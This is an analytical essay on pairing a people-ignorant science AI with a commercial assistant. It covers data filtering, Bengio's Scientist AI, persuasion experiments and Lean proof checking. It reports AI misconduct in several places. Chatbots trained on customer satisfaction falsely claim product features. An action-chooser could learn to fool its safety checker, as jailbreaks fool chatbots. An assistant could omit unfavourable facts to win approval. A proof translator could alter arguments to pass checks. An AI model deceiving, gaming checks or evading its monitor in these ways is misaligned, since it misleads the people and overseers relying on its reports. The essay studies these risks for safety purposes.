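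But the filtered models' ignorance offered almost no protection once a prompt supplied the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. An expert should be able to answer the questions from memory, while a layperson would need the abstract. When given the abstract, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well.

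Another method, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It stopped the filtered models from answering correctly even when the abstract contained the answer. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained a model on the missing material and supplied the abstract.

*Deep Ignorance* only partly supports the worry about a science-only AI. Each abstract contained the answer to its question, and the filtered models could understand the abstract because they had read hundreds of billions of tokens of other text. A science-only AI would have much less to start from. Telling it that the finance officer dislikes surprises would be of little use if it didn't know what a finance officer is or why anyone dislikes things. Facts about people are probably easier to restore than skill in dealing with them. But an assistant could spare the science-only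 AI from having to learn that skill by predicting the officer's reaction whenever asked.

O'Brien and colleagues add that if a model can find harmful information with a search tool, a person could usually use the same tool directly, so the model adds little. They also think the weakness could be useful, because a company that keeps control of its model could connect it to a database of sensitive knowledge for trusted users and disconnect it for everyone else. The developers of a science-only AI could control what the assistant sends back in much the same way.

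Later work has made filtering more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares removing whole documents with removing individual tokens, using medicine as the unwanted subject. Removing tokens worked better at every scale, and both methods became more effective as models grew. Models trained on filtered text scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and with token filtering their answers were correct up to 20 times less often than an unfiltered model's. So developers may find it easier to keep unwanted knowledge out of a large model than a small one. But these results concern models working without outside information, and larger models are generally also better at using information supplied in a prompt.

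### A predictor without goals

Unlike science-only AI, Bengio's Scientist AI learns about people from roughly the same texts as other language models, and it can predict people's plans and deceptions. It is meant to be safe because it has no goals, so it has no reason to use this knowledge against anyone. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true.

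*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives two main reasons why the Predictor should not acquire goals. The first is that its training data separate facts from claims, which should teach it to explain what people say instead of imitating them. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's announcement that its product is safe is evidence that the company said so, and the Predictor has to judge separately whether the product is safe. The second reason is that training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers in the world, so it gets no practice in steering events.

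Bengio and colleagues' main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor to C × R. Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training has favoured any of them, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many false answers that all fit together. They expect C to be small because training does not select for such a pattern. These arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured R or C for a real system.

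The guarantee covers only hidden goals in the Predictor itself. Bengio and colleagues write in their abstract that it does "not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system", meaning one that pursues goals through its own actions. They exclude from it deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and the safety of agents built around the Predictor. They leave open whether the guarantee holds when several Predictors interact, which is Spera's question about combinations. LawZero's public announcement of the work, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), repeats most of these limits.

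LawZero describes agency as depending on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the means to act), each a matter of degree. The Predictor is supposed to have a great deal of intelligence and very little of the other two. A scaffold, which is ordinary software around the Predictor, can supply both by receiving a goal, making a plan and proposing actions. In Spera's terms, agency is the output of a rule with three inputs, and the Predictor is safe because it has only one of them.

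LawZero's design includes a safeguard at this point. The scaffold must get the Predictor's estimate of how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, and it blocks the action if the estimate is too high. *AI Safety* recommends adding independent verification and operational controls across the whole system, since a trustworthy Predictor can't provide these alone. A science-only AI could not screen an assistant's actions in the same way, because it could not tell whether, for example, a letter to parents would mislead them.

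### Whether a model and its use make an agent

Critics of Scientist AI doubt that keeping goals out of one component keeps them out of the whole system. One critic pointed out that he could train an AI only to classify chess moves by quality. If someone always plays the highest-scoring move, the classifier and the player together behave like a chess-playing agent, although the classifier itself has not changed. Another critic went further and said that acting on such a system's advice in any way makes it an agent.

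A defender of the idea replied that this goes too far. He argued that a powerful agent is worrying because it chooses its outputs for their effects, and will choose different outputs if people try to prevent those effects, whereas a system that only reports what is true gives the same answer whatever people intend to do with it. He agreed that connecting such a system to the world in a loop, where it keeps receiving results and proposing the next step, could produce dangerous agency. He was less worried about people carrying out a plan that the system writes only once. The other participant was not so sure, since many people would use the answers as directly as possible, for instance by asking what code to put in a robot and then installing it.

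*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a related problem. If someone asks a science-only AI how to cure cancer, a truthful answer might include building an AI agent to work on cancer. The system wouldn't need a goal to give that answer, but people who followed it would still end up with an agent.

The defender seems right that using a system's answers does not automatically turn it into an agent, but his distinction gives limited comfort about the combined system. A science-only AI that designs one device for a city is like the plan that people carry out once. If an assistant reports every objection back to it and requests a new design that will overcome the objection, week after week, the pair is much closer to the loop, and what it pursues is adoption of the device. (Eric Drexler, a researcher who studies advanced technology, has argued that a collection of AI services need not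 amount to an agent at all.)

Bengio has since moved towards building agents. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said that an agent can be built by asking an honest Predictor how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal safely, and choosing actions based on the answers. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, remarked that critics had once objected to the plan because the Predictor could too easily be turned into an agent this way. Bengio agreed that he would do something like this, but thought he could preserve the safety guarantees. Those guarantees would still not stop people from using the AI for bad ends. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than people accidentally losing control of AI, partly because he sees a way to prevent the accidental loss of control.

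Bengio also described a risk of training the part that chooses actions separately from the part that checks them. The chooser could learn to find proposals that the checker wrongly rates as safe, much as users find prompts that get past a chatbot's restrictions. He called a fully adversarial contest "hopeless" for the checker, because no neural network is free of errors. He proposes using one network for both jobs and training it not to exploit its own uncertainty.

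A city that pairs a science-only AI with a commercial assistant can't adopt this solution, because the two are trained separately and training them together would teach the science-only AI about people. If the assistant's developers reward it for getting projects approved, it may learn to ask the technical questions that the science-only AI answers too favourably.

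## What passes between the science system and the assistant

Even an assistant with no stake in a project can weaken the audit of a science-only AI's designs, because it handles the messages between that AI and people. It turns what people need into a technical problem, and later explains the solution to the people who have to approve it. Facts about the approvers can slip into the problem, and the approvers may end up judging the explanation instead of the design.

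### Turning a need into a technical task

Suppose a city wants fewer infections in its schools. Before a science-only AI can help, someone has to turn that wish into a problem about air, light and chemistry. *Thoughts on Human Models* reserves this step for people, or for systems that do not model people. Kumar and Garrabrant explain the danger by comparison with school exams. If a student studies the subject, the exam score is a fair measure of what the student knows. A student who studies past exams instead may score just as well, but the score then measures skill at exams, and the higher it is, the less it reveals about knowledge of the subject. Similarly, an assistant that knows how the city will judge a design can include that information in the task it gives the science system, and the city's approval may then reveal less about whether the design prevents infections.

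For the air-disinfecting device, the city's engineers would set limits on noise and on ozone, which harms lungs. An assistant that has read thousands of complaints and inspection reports might add that the device must be acceptable to parents and pass review. The science-only AI could not use these requirements as stated, because it does not know what a parent or a review is. So a competent assistant would translate them into physical requirements: no visible glow, no smell, and ozone below the legal limit one metre under the unit, where inspectors hold their meters.

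Each of these ordinary-looking engineering requirements contains a fact about people. A device with no smell might give off less ozone, or it might turn the ozone into something equally harmful but odorless. A device that produces an acceptable meter reading might just blow its exhaust sideways, away from the meter. The science-only AI would not be deceiving anyone, because it has no information about inspectors. It would have found the easiest design that meets the requirements, which describe the inspection rather than the children's lungs. The audit is then no longer independent, even though the science-only AI is as ignorant of people as its developers intended.

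Keeping assistants out of this step would not stop every leak, because human engineers also know where inspectors hold their meters. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that even abstract tasks leak a little information, especially when someone has shaped them to stand for a human problem. A noise limit, for example, reveals that somebody will be listening. Which facts reach the science system probably matters more than how many. A good design has to keep ozone below the level that harms lungs, whereas knowing where the meter will be helps only a design that might otherwise fail. Engineers could therefore keep the facts about health in the assistant's draft and remove those about the inspection.

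They would have good reason to want that draft. Written specifications usually leave out something people care about, and Kumar and Garrabrant could not see how to automate writing them without modelling humans. A team might forget to mention noise, which an assistant would probably remember, and get a device as loud as a vacuum cleaner in every lesson.

### Revising until people accept

The leak grows when the city rejects a design and asks for another. Suppose the council turns down the first device because it hums. The assistant adds a stricter noise limit, and the second device is better because it is quieter. But a doctor on the council reports that some volunteers had sore eyes after a week in the test room. The assistant asks for a design that causes no soreness, and the science-only AI changes the wavelength of the lamp. The soreness disappears, but the new light still damages eyesight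 over several years. Because the revision removed the only early sign of this damage, the council approves the third device.

Whether such a loop does harm depends on whether the reviewers' objections point to the real fault. In the invented example from the earlier discussion of audits, the reviewers see 100 designs and approve 45 of the 50 good ones and 5 of the 50 bad ones, so 90 percent of the approved designs are good. If the city replaces each rejected design with an unrelated one, that share stays at 90 percent however many designs are rejected. Suppose instead that the assistant has the 50 rejected designs revised until the reviewers accept them all. If the revisions fix the real fault in 15 of the 45 bad designs and only hide it in the other 30, the city ends up with 65 good designs and 35 bad ones. If they fix it in all 45, the city ends up with 95 good designs.

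This is the outer-loop problem, which Kumar and Garrabrant thought mild because people need time for each round of repairs. An assistant that predicts the reviewers' objections well can run hundreds of rounds overnight and show the council only the last design. The pressure towards designs that merely look good could then be almost as strong as if the science-only AI had modelled the reviewers itself. The city can protect itself by never giving the assistant or the science-only AI the results of one test, so that they cannot revise a design to pass it.

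OpenAI paired a research model with an assistant in a similar way to work on a set of mathematical problems called First Proof. It had an internal model go back and forth with ChatGPT for "verification, formatting, and style", according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*. For some problems, people then picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was a "fast sprint" and less clean than a proper evaluation. Neither model was a science-only AI, but the arrangement shows that checking a result and polishing its presentation can easily happen in the same exchange.

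### When people judge the explanation

The science-only AI would answer the city with drawings, parts lists and pages of measurements, which few councillors could understand. The assistant turns them into two clear pages. It correctly states that no volunteer suffered lasting eye damage during testing, but leaves out that the tests lasted only six weeks, because earlier readers found such details confusing. The councillors base their opinion on these two pages, so they still know little about the lamp itself.

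An assistant can learn to write this way if its training rewards approval. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides firmer evidence of this than the disputed 2024 study of human evaluators. "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. The researchers reused the simulated shop and the trained chatbots from their work on hindsight. In 3,600 scenarios, a customer wanted a particular feature, and the researchers controlled what the chatbot knew about the cheapest product. They counted how often the chatbot claimed that the product had the feature, before and after training on customers' immediate satisfaction.

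| What the chatbot knew about the feature | Claimed it was there, before training | Claimed it was there, after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Each row covers a third of the scenarios, so before the training the chatbot's own information supported about 73 percent of its claims that the feature was there. Afterwards it supported 39 percent, compared with 33 percent for a chatbot that always made the claim. Separate multiple-choice tests showed that the model was not much more confused about the facts than before, but it had mostly stopped reporting them.

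These figures are for a model with 8 billion parameters, tiny by 2026 standards, whose training rewarded little except satisfaction. They show what that incentive can do, but a current assistant with broader training may be far more honest. Still, a company that sells an assistant to city governments has an obvious reason to reward it for satisfying readers.

Readers' preferences strengthen the incentive. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that people who rate answers often prefer a confident, slightly wrong answer to an accurate one full of reservations, so training teaches models to sound sure. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) suggests that sounding sure persuades people. In its first experiment, people took an online quiz for a reward while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human with an incentive to succeed argued for a particular answer.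 Claude was more persuasive than the humans whether its answer was right or wrong, so it raised people's scores when it argued for right answers and lowered them when it argued for wrong ones. An analysis of the wording suggested that Claude had expressed more conviction. But its advantage faded over repeated conversations, which is somewhat reassuring for a council that deals with the same assistant for years.

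Better training can make an assistant more honest without making it less effective. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes language models that learned to persuade by trial and error. They misbehaved substantially more, for instance by making up facts, when the reward depended only on how far they shifted a listener's beliefs. Some of the fabrication was deception and some was honest error. Combining explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting point and a reward that also depended on how the model persuaded could make models both better behaved and more persuasive.

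The councillors would probably decide better with an honest assistant than with the drawings alone, just as the quiz-takers did better when Claude argued for the truth. But they can't tell from two well-written pages whether the assistant is honest, so they have to trust an AI that models people. The science-only restriction was meant to make that trust unnecessary.

### Proofs that a computer can check

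The assistant's honesty matters much less if people can check the result without its help. The clearest examples are in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. A day later it withdrew three because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error ruined an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on.

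About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, and none of the withdrawn ones did, according to Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians. This is only weak evidence that machine checking protects against such errors, because all three withdrawals resulted from a single mistake and more than half of the manuscripts had no code anyway. A better reason for confidence is that a sign error that breaks an argument also breaks the formal proof, and the checker will reject that proof however fluent the accompanying prose is. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, records a warning in OpenAI's own notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

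*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that AI agents found bugs in Lean's own checker in 2026, and that Lean now comes with additional checkers.

A bigger gap lies between the code and the words around it. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but people still have to check that this is the statement they care about. The Xena Project gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but this version is false because it also allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, though it would reject any attempt to prove it.

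In the OpenAI release, about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never promised more than some code to go with each paper. Still, anyone who told a busy reader that "the proof is checked in Lean" for one of these papers would have misled them without saying anything false about the code.

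*The Footprint Moved* describes a check that the operators of Artificial Wasteland, a small website with 26 Lean files, made of their own pages after reading the Xena post. Six checkers accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files prove.

An expert can usually compare a theorem with its code quickly. One exception is the classification of finite simple groups. The formal proof that the company Axiom Math announced in October needs about 5,600 lines of definitions just to state the result. Xena reports no encounter with anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

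AI can help with the comparison if people organise the work well. *KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) describes a set of AI agents that translate the proofs in a statistics paper into Lean. Separate agents write and review, and they compare each formal statement with the paper before trying to prove it. Wang tested the system on three published papers as they stood before their public corrections, and it found the known error in each. When the same language model worked on the papers directly, some of the statements it reported as proved were narrower than those in the papers. The agents' verdicts never went beyond the evidence in Lean. So the way people set up the checking affected how far they could trust the same model's reports.

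Even when the formal statement is right, the argument in ordinary language may be wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, together with a version in Lean. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the two do not match. An AI that translates a proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it can change the argument to make it work. If the formal statement is faithful, people can rely on the theorem, but they can't assume that the written explanation correctly shows why it is true.

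Mathematicians already get explanations from assistants. A commentator quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon found most of the OpenAI papers hard to read even for experts. Fortnow had therefore asked Claude for a better version of the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which tasks computers can solve even approximately. Readers can trust the theorem because it has a Lean proof, but Claude's rewrite has no such proof behind it. That matters once someone wants to use the idea elsewhere. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects the new results to have practical value if and when mathematicians understand them, unless people are happy to leave both the understanding and the applications to AI.

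### Where direct checks run out

Similar checks work for some results outside pure mathematics. De Moura (2026), who created the Lean language, describes how a general-purpose AI converted a widely used data-compression program to Lean and then proved it correct for every possible input. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) suggests using the same method to check that a set of security policies is consistent.

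Formalisation is now fast enough to make this practical. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the first formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* gives a rough estimate of 132,800 hours for people to formalise OpenAI's 166-page paper, which OpenAI formalised in 17 hours.

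A proof could establish that the air-disinfecting device's control software never runs the lamp above a set power. Showing that this power is safe for eyes requires an experiment, because safety depends on how living tissue responds to light.

Experiments can also test the device without relying on the assistant. Engineers can release a harmless virus into a sealed room, switch on the device and count what survives, and the assistant can't change that count by writing well. But it can still influence the audit if it chooses which experiments to run, how long they last or which results to mention. To keep the audit independent, the city should have a laboratory plan the tests without the assistant's help and give the main figures directly to the councillors. A technically minded councillor can then ask, for example, why the tests on eyes lasted only six weeks.

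A longer trial would help, but it could still miss harm that is rare or slow. If the device injured 1 child in 100 over a year, a trial that put 300 children in classrooms with it for that long would still have about a 5 percent chance of finding no injuries, since 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is about 0.05. In a city with 100,000 schoolchildren, a risk of that size would mean 1,000 injuries. A one-year trial also could not directly reveal damage that begins in the third year, however many children took part. The council would have to rely on an argument about light and tissue, and the assistant would explain that argument unless the council hired its own experts.

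People can therefore check a theorem, a program with a precise specification or the number of viruses left in a room without trusting the assistant, provided they check that the test matches the claim. They can't check in advance for an injury that would take years to appear, and no measurement can settle whether cleaner air is worth more to the city than smaller classes. The council could install the device in a few schools first and measure the pupils' eyes every year. This would replace much of the argument with evidence, but it would bring back some of the delay the city had hoped to avoid by using an assistant.

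## Persuading people to adopt a technology

Even a trial in a few schools needs the agreement of parents whose children will sit under the lamp, and some will refuse. If an assistant only has to explain the design, it succeeds once parents understand it, whatever they decide. Persuading them succeeds only when they change their minds, so an assistant gets better at it by getting better at influencing people. Persuasion is therefore the kind of deployment work where the objection is strongest.

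### Three letters to a parent

Informing people means giving them what they need to make a decision without aiming at a particular answer. A persuader aims at one, fairly or unfairly. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe rational persuasion as a process with open goals that relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. It works only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation avoids that scrutiny, for example by exploiting biases.

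Suppose the city's assistant is writing to a mother whose son has asthma, and can send her one of three letters about the air-disinfecting device. The results in the letters are invented.

- A full statement: the device removed 90 percent of a test virus from a sealed room in ten minutes, and no volunteer suffered lasting eye damage. But the tests lasted only six weeks, some volunteers had sore eyes, and nobody has tested the device on children.
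- A selective appeal: her son missed eleven days of school last winter, the device removed 90 percent of a test virus in ten minutes, and no volunteer suffered lasting eye damage.
- A false claim of consensus: every association of children's doctors in the country supports the device. In fact, none of them has taken a position.

The full statement informs her. The claim of consensus is a lie and therefore manipulation, but one phone call to an association would expose it. The selective appeal is harder to classify because everything in it is true. The problem is what the assistant left out, not that it mentioned her son. A family doctor would mention him too, and a child with asthma may well have more to gain from clean air. If the letter openly asks for her support and links to the full results, it is ordinary advocacy. But if the assistant left out the six weeks because it predicted that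 she would refuse on learning about them, it has got around her judgement as effectively as a lie would. Someone who checks each claim for accuracy will find nothing wrong in either case.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

How much a chatbot needs to know about people to change their minds depends on what makes it persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments on this with 76,977 people in the UK. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and, on average, moved people about 9 points further towards the model's side than people in a control group moved. The researchers then compared the effects of different models, training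 methods and instructions.

| What differed | Extra change in opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| A second model that picked the reply most likely to persuade (tested on open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
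| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Tailoring messages to the person added the least. The researchers gave models the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, or trained them on such details together with age, gender and politics, and no method added more than one point. Model size helped, but less than training did. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation between conditions. Some psychological techniques, such as recasting an issue in the listener's own moral terms, did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

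Smaller studies had mixed results on tailoring messages, but none of these found a large effect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found shifts of 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and no evidence that a customised message or a conversation did better than a single generic message. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* found a benefit when messages matched people's political ideology. A sizeable difference in how liberal people were (one standard deviation) was associated with a difference of about $2 out of $100 in donations to a politician who used the matching message.

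So a persuader seems to need little information about the particular person it is talking to, but it may still need a model of people in general. All 19 models had learned from huge amounts of human writing, so they could already predict to some extent which facts people find convincing. The second model, which picked the replies, was plainly a model of people, because it had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how a person's opinion would change. With its help, a small, 8-billion-parameter model improved from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o.

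A science-only AI could supply the facts about lamps, ozone and viruses, and city staff could list parents' likely worries in an afternoon. If most of the persuasive effect comes from the facts, the city might get much of it from that list and a good fact sheet. It would then need an assistant mainly to answer unexpected questions.

### Against expert humans

An assistant adds more to the danger if it persuades better than the people who would otherwise do the job. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders. Participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text, without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about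 eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted participants' views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more.

Coaching helped the debaters only a little. Forty-three of them practised against the AI in two four-hour sessions and saw what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. When they tried again, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

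Holding the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed worked much better, reducing its lead over the coached debaters to zero. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasion. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans, so confident wording did not explain its lead, although the earlier quiz experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet had suggested it might.

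Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims. If they do, an assistant that sends the mother 37 claims because it has learned that long lists work would be exploiting a bias, and its letter would come close to manipulation even though every sentence in it was true.

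These participants were paid members of the public. A health regulator is probably harder to persuade, because it has expert staff, reads a submission over weeks and can demand the raw data. The experiments offer slight evidence for this, as the AI's lead over the human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. But knowing more about a policy than other members of the public is very different from reviewing technical files for a living, so these results don't provide an estimate of how a regulator would respond.

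### From agreement to action

A technology spreads when people act, for example by voting for it, paying for it or signing a consent form. Agreement is not enough, and it is a poor guide to whether people will act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

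The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment. Arguing with facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions but gained the fewest signatures of the eight strategies, at 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act gained 21.2 points, leading them from small commitments to larger ones gained 20.6, and a mixture of all the strategies gained 23.7. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't yet support the cause and gained signatures mainly among people who already did.

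Facts would help most with a parent who distrusts the lamp. A parent who likes the idea but hasn't returned the consent form needs prompting, and the most effective ways to prompt people draw on knowledge of how people behave rather than knowledge of lamps. A city that limited its assistant to facts would therefore be less able to prompt parents to act, but if the petition results applied here, it would still get about two thirds of the effect of the best strategy.

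This pattern did not hold in every test. When Claude Opus 4.6 competed with professional canvassers to raise money for Save the Children, it relied on facts about what a donation achieves. People donated 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus with Claude than with the canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years, though presumably most of that did not come from typed conversations.

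Most of the effect fades. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. This is reassuring about parents, who would have to accept the box on the ceiling for years, but less so about the council, which needs to be convinced only on the evening of the vote. The city may sign a ten-year contract before the councillors' enthusiasm fades.

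### Influence campaigns in the field

Outside experiments, getting anyone to listen is usually the difficult part. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described covert campaigns by Russian and Iranian operators who had used ChatGPT. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Iranian operators posed as seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. They also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone liked or answered.

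The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Their widest success relied on old-fashioned impersonation. By their own account, they posed as an education authority in Peru and got some schools to hold events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. A Polish news report on one event then prompted a member of the European Parliament to respond. OpenAI found that in some other cases the operators took credit for events they had not caused, so their reports are weak evidence of success.

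Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranian operators write articles that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets, which he thought they would have struggled to do a few years earlier. But the articles reached readers through the outlets' reputations. LAist reported that Ben Nimmo, who investigates such campaigns for OpenAI, had similarly said of earlier operations that AI helps with producing text but not with the main problem, which is distribution.

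Some covert campaigns already try to influence public attitudes to a technology. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that the company banned.

The failed comments don't show that an assistant doing deployment work would have little effect, because deployment work provides an audience that foreign propagandists have lacked. Covert operators have to invent an institution that people trust, while an assistant working for a city writes on behalf of one that already exists, and parents open its letters. A parent who writes to the city with a worry is also waiting for an answer, so the exchange is close to the long, attentive conversations that researchers had to pay people to have.

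### Limiting a persuader to the evidence

Someone who accepts the objection will argue that an assistant that can persuade parents to adopt an air-disinfecting device can persuade them of something else as soon as someone changes its instructions. Experiments support this. In work that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, chatbots argued for either candidate in national elections. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that a chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the shifts in opposition voters were about 10 points. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told four chatbots to argue for immigration or against the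 minimum wage, and all four did so in every conversation.

A defender of the arrangement can reply that the city doesn't need everything the assistant can do. It could allow only true statements, tell readers that an AI is trying to persuade them, and require the assistant to include all the important evidence, even when it is unfavourable. The mother would then receive either the full statement or the appeal about her son with the six weeks and the sore eyes put back. These rules would remove most of the danger if honest argument already accounts for most of the persuasion.

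The evidence on truth favours the defender, because false claims seem to help persuade people mainly by adding to the number of claims made. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the experiments with debaters, true and false claims were about equally persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues likewise found that how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds.

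But that can also make chatbots less accurate. There are only so many true claims to make about any device, and David Rand, a senior researcher on both 2025 projects, suspects that a chatbot told to keep producing facts eventually starts inventing them. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The training method that picked the most persuasive replies also made open-weight models slightly less accurate, although nobody had rewarded them for making false claims.

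A rough calculation suggests that if a city required its AI assistant to make only accurate claims, the assistant would be only slightly less persuasive. In the most persuasive conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues identified, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30 percent of them were inaccurate. Removing those would leave about 15. If each claim adds 0.3 points, the assistant would lose about 2 points of a 16-point effect. The 0.3 figure is a correlation, so the actual loss could be larger or smaller.

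Readers would not enforce the limit themselves. In the debating experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied. Instructing the assistant to stick to facts would not be enough either. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the election chatbots were instructed to do so and still made inaccurate claims, more of them when they argued for candidates on the right. Someone would have to check the letters before the assistant sends them.

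Disclosure weakens persuasion more, because it gives people a reason to resist. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested short warnings that language models can sound confident while presenting one side of an issue. In its second study, some people also learned which answer the AI had been instructed to promote. As the title indicates, such warnings help, but they don't fully protect people. The participants in the election experiments knew that an AI would try to persuade them, yet many of the Canadians and Poles still moved by about 10 points.

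Completeness is the hardest limit to keep, and these experiments don't show how much support it would lose, because their persuaders argued for one side. Even the control group in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues read information cards that favoured one option. One sentence about sore eyes could easily lose the city more support than five sentences about viruses had gained. If a group opposed to the device used an unrestricted assistant to send parents dozens of claims in an evening, some of them false, the city's staff would be tempted to leave sore eyes out of their own letters. They could tell themselves, correctly, that they had written nothing untrue. But Rand warns that arguments made of accurate claims can still mislead by omission, and leaving out the sore eyes would turn the letters into the selective appeal.

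A city has reasons to resist that temptation. It will deal with the same parents for years, and the loss of trust from one discovered omission could outweigh the benefit of the device. It can also publish the full results where its opponents will find them, which makes omissions in its letters easier to expose. A company that sells the device and moves on to the next city has weaker reasons. The reply is therefore fairly strong for truth, which is easy to maintain and which outsiders can check claim by claim, but much weaker for completeness, which is harder to maintain and which only someone who knows what is missing can check.

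The debating results suggest that the city could also cap the length and speed of the assistant's messages, a limit anyone could check. At the debaters' pace, the AI was no more persuasive than they were. But the full statement and its reservations can't fit into 50 words, so the city would have to publish the complete results separately and apply the cap only to conversations. Even with the cap, the assistant would argue as well as a coached champion debater and could do so with every parent in the city at once. All of these rules also work only if the assistant follows them.

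### The laboratories' rules on manipulation

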